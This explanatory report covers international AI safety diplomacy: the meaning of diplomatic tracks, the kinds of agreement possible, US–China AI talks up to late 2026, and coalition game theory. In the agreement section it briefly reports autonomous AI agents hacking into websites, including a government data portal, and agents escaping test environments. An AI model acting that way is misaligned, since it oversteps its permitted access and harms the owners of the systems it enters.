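# Who must take part in international AI safety negotiations, and what track 2 and track 3 dialogues contribute

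## What are tracks 1, 2 and 3, and what could an AI safety agreement contain?

In international negotiations on AI safety, states try to agree on how to reduce the dangers that artificial intelligence creates across borders. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, share concerns that include attacks on infrastructure, AI helping people build biological weapons, and operators losing control of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks online by themselves.

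Scientists, retired officials and campaigners hold these conversations across borders, as governments do, and diplomats sort the channels into numbered "tracks" according to who takes part. An agreement may depend on people who never join official negotiations, such as the engineers who run the most capable AI systems, so the unofficial tracks are directly relevant to who must take part.

### The tracks

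Track 1 is official diplomacy, in which government representatives discuss something their governments may sign. *Peace Terms*, a glossary from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), describes it as formal discussion, usually among senior political and military leaders, of matters such as cease-fires and treaties. An AI example is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China, which Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

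Track 2 is unofficial talks among experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* specifies that no government takes part. One AI example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of discussions between American and Chinese scientists, which *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Ding, 2025) classifies as track 2.

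Whether an exchange counts as track 2 also depends on its purpose. Johnny Walsh, one of the practitioners USIP interviewed, remarks that gatherings which have always taken place, such as academic exchanges, are now often called track 2. Such exchanges are common in AI research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other pair of countries. Some of that work concerns AI safety, even though the two governments cooperate little. A jointly written paper may well do more for safety than a conference, but it becomes part of track 2 only when someone intends to take the result to the people who negotiate.

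Track 1.5 lies between tracks 1 and 2. Serving officials meet outside experts, but the officials attend in a personal capacity so that they can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. For example, staff of a government testing institute could attend a closed workshop as individuals and discuss with company researchers and foreign academics how to examine a model before its release. In *Peace Terms*, "track 1.5" can also mean that officials authorise private persons to negotiate for them.

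The lines between tracks are less firm in Asia. *Track Two* (2015), an entry in *The Asia-Pacific Security Lexicon*, lists civilian and military officials acting in a private capacity among the usual participants in track 2. Elsewhere, their presence would make the meeting track 1.5. The entry also cites the scholar Pauline Kerr, who observed that some participants come from government-funded institutes that are called "non-governmental", and that a few of these institutes are the research arms of foreign or defence ministries. In AI talks in the region, participants' job titles are therefore a poor guide to how close they are to power, and it is more useful to ask whom they can reach after the meeting.

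*Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010) reports that some scholars instead define the tracks by function, calling any direct effort to bring the parties to an agreement "track I", whoever runs it. Its example is Mozambique, where the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay organisation, started by building personal relationships and ended up running the peace talks. This report is about who takes part, so definitions based on participants are more useful here.

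### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary of tracks dates from the Cold War. *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981) considers what Americans and Russians could constructively discuss, including strategic arms limitation. At the time, Joseph Montville worked at the Foreign Service Institute, the State Department's training school. The article appeared in the winter 1981–82 issue of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which probably explains why some accounts date the term to 1982.

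Montville recalled in his 2006 essay *Track Two Diplomacy* that the article first defined track 2 as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and assumed, rather hopefully, that an appeal to good will and reasonableness could resolve or ease a conflict. In 1987 he defined it more tightly, as a way to help leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without bargaining for advantage. It was in no way a substitute for relations between governments. He also gave it two further tasks, economic cooperation and educating public opinion so that leaders could take risks for peace more safely. Much of what others now call track 3 is close to the second task.

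John McDonald, a retired American ambassador, found two tracks too few. By his own account in McDonald's *The Institute for Multi-Track Diplomacy*, he went to five in 1989 and then, in a book with Louise Diamond in 1991, to nine:

1. government
2. professional conflict resolution
3. business
4. private citizens
5. research, training and education
6. activism
7. religion
8. funding
9. communications and the media

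The scheme works as a checklist. Applied to AI, it gives separate tracks to the companies that build the systems (business), the scientists who study their dangers (research) and the foundations that pay for the meetings (funding), all of whom simpler schemes tend to leave out. Its numbering can confuse readers, because texts that follow Diamond and McDonald use "track 3" for business, while most writing on diplomacy does not.

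### Two meanings of track 3

In peacebuilding, track 3 is contact between ordinary people on the two sides of a conflict, organized by individuals and private groups, mostly at the grassroots. The Folke Bernadotte Academy (FBA), a Swedish government agency for peace work, relates this use of the term to a model that the peace scholar John Paul Lederach developed in the 1990s. Lederach pictured a society as a pyramid, with top leaders (track I) at the point, middle-range leaders (track II) below them and the grassroots at the base.

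Writers on Asian regional diplomacy mean something more combative by track 3. *Track Three* (2015), from the same lexicon as the entry on track 2, applies the term to non-governmental organisations, transnational networks and advocacy coalitions that claim to represent people far from the centre of power and tend to oppose official policy. *Track three diplomacy and human rights in Southeast Asia* (Kraft, 2002) studies a typical case, the Asia Pacific Coalition for East Timor, which campaigned for the territory's self-determination.

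The two uses overlap, since *Peace Terms* includes political and legal advocacy in its grassroots definition. They differ mainly in audience. Peacebuilders on track 3 address the other community, while Asian advocacy networks address governments, often their own.

In the chapters that follow, track 3 covers both contact and advocacy by citizens and civil society groups outside government and expert circles. On AI, it is mostly advocacy. For example, PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants governments to halt the training of more powerful systems, demonstrated in several countries shortly before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Such demonstrations are track 3 in the Asian sense.

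*Track Three* calls the label a misnomer in its Asian sense, because most of the groups it covers have only an indirect link to policy and some refuse to be a "track" for fear that governments will co-opt them. Non-democratic governments have also often strongly opposed these groups' presence in regional security dialogues. AI talks that include China could face both problems, with campaigners unwilling to take part and the Chinese government opposed to including them.

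### Three terms from the technology

A *frontier developer* is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Few exist because training such a model takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the right hardware can then run or alter the model, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

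An *AI chip* is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time, as training and running a large model require. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

### Four kinds of agreement

"An AI safety agreement" can mean anything from a promise to exchange test results to a treaty with inspectors. The four kinds discussed here are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, based on how much a party stands to lose if the other side breaks its word.

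**Exchange of information.** The parties tell each other what they know about risks and how they test for them. For example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). A party that withholds information does little harm, since the others know as much as they did before. Sharing too much is riskier, because a detailed account of how a laboratory tests for dangerous abilities can also help a rival build them. Each side therefore has a reason to keep the exchange shallow.

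**Notification of incidents.** Each party promises to warn the other when something specified goes wrong. The argument for this is that one party could otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu makes the fair objection that everything depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who is at each end of the line. A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash would each call for a different official. Governments can also report only what they have learned, and a company will usually know first.

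In **parallel commitments**, each side undertakes to behave in a certain way and keeps to it for its own reasons. The meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 may have produced one. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Bessent as saying that the two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. It also cites the Chinese state agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The two accounts differ slightly, and a commitment that each side words for itself is easy to keep partly because it is easy to reinterpret. Still, no general staff wants weapons that act against its orders, so self-interest reduces the need for inspections here.

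Under **verified limits**, the parties accept a ceiling on AI development itself, for example on the computing power used to train one model, and some means of checking compliance. No such agreement was near in late 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Trump declared in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

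The last two kinds differ in whether a country gains from its own restraint even if its rival doesn't hold back. Suppose that restraint brings a country a benefit *a* at home, through fewer accidents, and a loss *c* in progress, while the other country's restraint is worth *d* to it. If *a* is greater than *c*, the country holds back whatever its rival does, and a parallel commitment is enough. If *a* is smaller than *c* but *a* + *d* is greater, both countries gain when both hold back, but each gains more by cheating, which is why verification is needed. For example, if *a* is 2, *c* is 3 and *d* is 4, mutual restraint yields 3 to each side, but a country that cheats while the other keeps its promise gets 4.

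The sketch assumes that a country loses the same amount by holding back, whatever its rival does. In a race, part of that loss comes from falling behind, and that part disappears when the rival slows down too. If the remaining loss is small enough, neither side wants to cheat, though each still needs to know that the other is holding back. Much of the disagreement over whether an AI treaty is possible is about which of these situations the two powers are in.

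Different kinds of agreement involve different participants. For example, suppose the United States and China wanted to deal with incidents like the one OpenAI acknowledged in 2026, in which its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

| Kind of agreement | What the parties would do | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Compare ways of catching an agent that leaves its test environment | Testing bodies on both sides, and developers willing to share their methods |
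| Notification of incidents | Warn quickly that an intrusion was an accident | The developer that ran the agent, an official at each end, and the state whose systems the agent entered |
| Parallel commitments | Require their own developers to isolate agents during training and testing | Each government with authority over such developers, and the developers themselves |
| Verified limits | Cap the training of such agents and check the data centres | Everyone with enough chips to break the cap, the states that host or supply those chips, and inspectors whom both sides accept |

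Whether Australia needs to take part depends on the type of agreement. It could stay out of an exchange between American and Chinese testers and lose only some knowledge, but a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have done nothing for the Australian government, whose portal the agents had entered. OpenAI's role also depends on the agreement. A laboratory that declines to share its testing methods makes an exchange less useful, but one that conceals a break-in prevents its government from reporting it, however sincerely that government has promised to do so. A verified limit would need still more participants, and open-weight models complicate it further. A cap on training does not affect a capable model that is already on thousands of private machines, whose owners no negotiator could bring together.

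## Who takes part in official AI safety talks today?

At the end of 2026, the most consequential official talks on AI safety involve only the United States and China, and trade and finance officials lead them. Nearly every government also belongs to some wider forum on AI. These forums have mostly produced declarations and scientific reports, and in most of them either the United States or China is absent or limits its involvement.

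### The talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. According to the ministry's account in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), officials from China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator also attended.

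The meeting produced no joint statement and no project. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue". The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the choice of delegates. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also describe a mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The contrast is slightly overstated, since the two Americans in charge were policy officials and Yang's team included representatives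 of the bodies that regulate Chinese AI.

The clearer difference was in who led. Geopolitechs pointed out that Beijing chose the department that manages relations with Washington over the foreign ministry's arms control department, which negotiates on global AI governance. Beijing seems to have treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which cooperation could steady the whole relationship.

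Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety China, credits the Geneva meeting with this result, though the evidence for a link is mainly that the statement came after the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that each side had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

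The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for almost two years. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump visited Beijing five weeks later. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

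The American account was less definite. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not formally announced anything by then. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. He expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months.

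The talks eventually began in September, between trade negotiators. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The public accounts name Bessent and He but no technical experts, so it is hard to judge whether the two teams were better matched than in Geneva.

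Xi's state visit to Washington followed, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed two results: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit still ended without a formal AI agreement. The two sides also differed slightly on terminology. The White House told reporters that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence".

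In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He confirmed that each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

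Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced their understanding on military AI on television the next day, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first describes the understanding as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" and then as ruling out a "major military operation" started without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Washington has not said whether a commander may approve an operation as a whole or must confirm every strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

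On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content or timing. A day or so earlier, at APEC, he had rejected "globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he objects to multilateral rules but not to a bilateral arrangement.

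*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November and that preparations were again going through the trade mechanism. Public reporting in early December left it unclear whether the session had taken place. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi that year as days away. They were expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

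The defence officials who would have to carry out a promise on military AI have been meeting in separate talks. The Korea Times lists a session in Washington on 2 and 3 November about crisis communication, and another in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November about avoiding unsafe encounters at sea. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. This does not rule out military participation in the AI dialogue, but so far a finance minister has been the one to explain what the two countries' armed forces may delegate to AI.

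### How earlier channels failed

The United States and China have set up communication channels before, then found them closed or useless when they needed them. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, describes several kinds of failure.

In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended military and law enforcement dialogues as well as talks on climate change. The climate talks were unrelated to the dispute, but China cut them because the United States valued them. It could suspend a successful AI dialogue for the same reason. Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade talks may protect it, since both governments want those to continue, but a breakdown over tariffs could then end the AI dialogue too.

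The failure of 2023 is more worrying for the new incident channel. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had built for crises. The equipment worked, but the Chinese military chose not to connect the call. Kimmel fears that the same could happen during a politically sensitive AI incident. Naming the people on each end of the line and having them speak regularly about minor matters would make refusing a call more awkward, though still possible.

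The 2015 cyber pledge broke down for another reason. During Xi's state visit that year, both governments promised not to conduct or "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Outsiders can sometimes trace an intrusion to a country, but they can rarely show what its government knew or intended, and neither side trusted the other to judge. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. An AI incident channel could face a similar problem whenever one government assures the other that an intrusion was an accident.

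### Should the talks set limits, draw red lines or only exchange practices?

Specialists disagree about what the officials should be trying to achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, has the most ambitious aim. He wants agreements that would probably slow China's AI development somewhat and also put "modest constraints" on what American systems can do. He also argues for tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He thinks these goals are compatible, and wants export controls left out of the safety talks. Beijing might well disagree, because it would be accepting limits from a rival that was openly trying to hold it back. Kimmel makes a related point about nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

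The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the dialogue could become a crisis management mechanism, in which the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. He does not expect arms control.

MacCarthy and Schonander consider even that too much for the next phase. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet often and share what they know about a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would also compare ways of testing models before release and keeping them within safe environments. MacCarthy and Schonander take their framework from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who proposes "parallel" discussions and actions. Neither side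 would adopt a safety measure only because the other did. Red lines might follow once the experts had built some trust.

Open-weight models are one reason for this modesty. Almost all of China's models are open, and Chinese companies use them to enter foreign markets. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure on open models as an attempt to weaken a competitor. The United States would also struggle to justify such pressure, since its own AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models.

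But an exchange also has limits. Kimmel reports that American hawks argue that long talks benefit whichever side prefers the status quo, and that both governments may want a dialogue mainly so they can announce it. Two teams could compare testing methods for years while neither government required its companies to use them. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the parties should not aim even for shared norms, but the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which they offer as a possible model, looks very much like a shared norm.

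Events have already moved somewhat beyond a pure exchange. An incident channel is part of what Triolo had in mind, though without the red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander allowed for a commitment to make contact when something urgent happens, but the two sides would still need a small negotiation over what counts as urgent, and each will want the other to report more than it reports itself.

Chinese experts hold a similar range of views. The three cited here answered a survey by AI Safety China and do not speak for the government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps such as technical exchanges and joint or parallel exercises. Her colleague Sun Chenghao considers agreed red lines essential and would extend the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges on incident reporting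 and model testing, but warns that China would not join frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

Kimmel tried to measure how much experience affects these expectations. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people involved in track 2 work on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive government dialogue. The track 2 participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The ratings are weak evidence about the odds, since they come from only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts. The gap is still suggestive because the more pessimistic group was the one that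 had negotiated with Beijing as officials.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. On most of these, the two governments fear a third party more than each other. Singer similarly wants the two sides to compare how they organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge developers feed into models.

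Testing specialists could exchange practices on their own, but talks on red lines for cyber operations would also need intelligence and military officials. When China was rumoured to be sending Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, Triolo argued that a senior politician would help only if both sides also brought people who understood the technology. Kimmel suggests that governments also ask outsiders what to discuss. After the May summit, the US government invited public comments on the planned US-China Board of Trade, and he would like it to do the same for AI safety.

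McGuire, Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about much else, but they all want to keep AI chips out of any deal. Singer rejects "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Keeping the two issues separate is harder now that Bessent and He lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. China raised such restrictions in Geneva, where security and technology officials led the American team, and it has more reason to raise them with Bessent, whose department helped write the latest ones.

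### Membership of the wider forums

The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The United States and China both signed it, but they have taken different positions in most of the forums since.

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Signed the declaration | Signed the declaration |
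| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Signed | Attended the ministers' session but did not sign |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Network of AI safety institutes, from November 2024 | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| International AI Safety Report | Backed the first edition but not the second | Backed both editions |
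| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against the appointment of its members | Voted in favour |

More than eighty countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, far more than at Bletchley, but its commitments were voluntary and ranged well beyond safety. Summit organizers have found it easiest to include both the United States and China when the declaration commits them to little.

The network of AI safety institutes is smaller and more technical. It connects the government bodies that test advanced models, and its first members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that it left China out. The United States and China therefore have to use their own dialogue if they want to compare testing methods. MacCarthy and Schonander hope this dialogue might later grow into a wider network of specialised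 agencies, provided it stays away from regulation.

The International AI Safety Report depends less on diplomats. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than a hundred experts contribute, and an advisory panel includes nominees from about thirty countries. The United States did not back the second edition, published in February 2026, but people still used it. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report in an essay arguing that general-purpose AI was advancing rapidly and that its risks had become a global issue.

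The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Groups outside government could send submissions. The Assembly also created a scientific panel of forty people, who serve as individuals. It appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Americans sit on the panel even though their government opposes it.

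Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. China, by contrast, has called for the UN to be the main channel since at least the Geneva meeting. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts value the UN for giving developing countries a voice, and Cai likewise insists that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. China also benefits because most UN members are developing countries, and the United States can easily be outvoted there.

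China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, with Shanghai as a possible home, and MacCarthy and Schonander still described it as a proposal a year later. They mention a competing idea from a G7 meeting, a US-led coalition that would shape the rules for AI. Both plans would let one power choose the initial members, so neither offers an obvious place for China and the United States to meet.

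The G20 includes the United States, China and many of the larger middle powers, so it is a plausible place for a broader agreement. The American government, which holds the presidency in 2026, does not want to use it that way. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda and saw Miami mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

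## When does an agreement need a particular party?

A seat in the G20 or the UN General Assembly does not make a state necessary to an AI agreement. An indispensable party is an actor without whose consent or compliance a given agreement would fail, and there are five tests for one:

1. It can do what the agreement forbids.
2. It supplies others who can.
3. It can block ratification or enforcement.
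4. It holds something that verification needs.
5. Its absence would cost the agreement acceptance.

Which parties an agreement needs depends on what it covers. As Gilligan points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), there is no reason to include states that don't border the Black Sea in a treaty to clean it up. A ban on using AI models to design pathogens would involve many more people than a cap on very large training runs, since a much smaller model might be enough to design one.

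An agreement may need a party that supplies something essential, and Taiwan is the obvious example. It has no leading frontier developer, but it makes most of the world's AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, treats this as a complication. Other parties are needed because they can block an agreement, often through a formal rule. The nuclear test-ban treaty, for example, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Verification may depend on a data centre operator whose records show how its customers use their chips.

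Acceptance is the easiest of the five tests to invoke, because almost any excluded government can complain that the rules lack legitimacy. The complaint has practical force if that government can undermine the rules, for example by letting smugglers move chips through its ports or by hosting developers who want to escape regulation, but then it also passes one of the other tests. Acceptance matters most by itself when an agreement is only a shared norm, with no inspections or penalties.

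### Who must sign, and who need not

An agreement needs the signature of any government that could make it fail and that nobody else can compel to comply. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* explains that a treaty binds only the states that are party to it, a customary rule that the Vienna Convention puts in writing. No rule obliges a state to become a party. The Institute's draft accepts that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, will join only if that suits their interests.

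Negotiators can bind a party through an intermediary. Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, so its signature on a treaty would cause trouble, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. The Institute's draft mentions this as a precedent. More commonly, a government can bind companies by making its treaty promise a condition of their licences. The method depends on the intermediary's leverage, so it fails for the anonymous owners of copied open-weight models, over whom nobody has any.

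For a third group, consultation is enough. Negotiators need engineers to explain which records would reveal a large training run, but a promise from each engineer would add nothing. The same goes for scientists who know when a model becomes dangerous.

### Why most states may prefer to stay out

A state may want an agreement to exist but not want to be part of it. The economist Scott Barrett worked out the consequences in the 1990s, mainly for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such treaties, so each state must find it worthwhile to join and to stay. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a version of the analysis that needs little more than arithmetic.

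In a hypothetical group of ten equal states, each state that holds back loses 3.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that held back alone would lose 3.5 to gain 1, so without a treaty no state holds back and each gets 0. If all ten joined a treaty, each would get 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

Treaty members decide together whether to exercise restraint. With *k* members, restraint gives each member *k* − 3.5, which is negative for three members and positive for four. The stable coalition therefore has four members, who gain 0.5 each, while the six outsiders gain 4 each without restraining themselves.

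If one member left, the remaining three would each get −0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the member that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth state would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 by staying out.

Barrett argues that the ten states can't do better by agreeing to all stop if anyone leaves, because they wouldn't carry out the threat. After one departure, the remaining nine would still get 5.5 each by continuing and 0 by stopping, and since diplomats can always meet again, they would renegotiate. The threat is credible only in a coalition so small that, if one member left, the rest would no longer gain by continuing.

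The size of the stable coalition depends on the cost of restraint, and in a discouraging way:

| Cost of restraint to each state | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain to all ten states | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Barrett finds that, in general, a treaty can keep a large number of states cooperating fully only if the total gains from cooperation are small. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the founding models typically predict two or three members unless something else rewards joining.

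In this model any four states are enough, so no particular state is indispensable until four have joined, and then all four are. Barrett notes that if states choose one after another, the early ones stay out and the last ones have to join, because the treaty would fail without them. A state therefore gains by announcing early and convincingly that it will never join. Some governments' public hostility to AI rules could be such a bargaining position, though it could just as well be sincere.

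Barrett also argues that a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving a treaty is strong enough to stop them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. However, his model assumes that all parties can see what the others do. A state that secretly trained a forbidden model would keep the benefits of membership until others found out, so cheating remains a separate problem for limits on AI.

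Barrett's results also depend on the assumption that states are equal. Finus and McGinty (2015) allow costs and benefits to differ between states and find that asymmetry can help cooperation, which reverses some of Barrett's more pessimistic conclusions. The AI powers are very unequal, so the figure of four members shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Even in Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation if they are the only ones involved.

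Outsiders might join if they were penalized for staying out. In the ten-state example, a new member loses 3.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so joining always leaves it 2.5 worse off. A penalty of more than 2.5 on every outsider would bring in all ten, if the members were willing to impose it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used the threat of trade restrictions in this way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI, in which a coalition of democracies would open its markets only to AI services certified as safe.

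A small coalition's market may be too small for its trade threats to hurt. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game. States want to join if they expect enough others to join, so the plan can fail simply because they expect too few to do so.

### When one actor can harm everyone

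So far, each state's restraint has helped a little by itself, but this may not hold for some AI dangers. If a single developer anywhere could release an engineered pandemic or lose control of a very capable system, everyone else's restraint would provide little protection.

Suppose again that there are ten states, with the same cost of 3.5, but that each gets a benefit of 10 if all ten hold back and nothing otherwise. When the other nine are holding back, the tenth gets 6.5 by joining them and 0 by refusing. It can't free-ride, because its refusal would eliminate the benefit. But if it expects any of the others to refuse, it would lose 3.5 by holding back and achieve nothing. The states therefore face a problem of mutual assurance, in which universal restraint and no restraint are both stable and every state is indispensable.

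*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence has this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma. Each side would rather cooperate than race, but wants to race if the other does. If so, the prospects for diplomacy are better, because an assurance problem mostly needs coordination. Barrett (2016) has called the international system very good at coordination and very bad at enforcement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also offers hope that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

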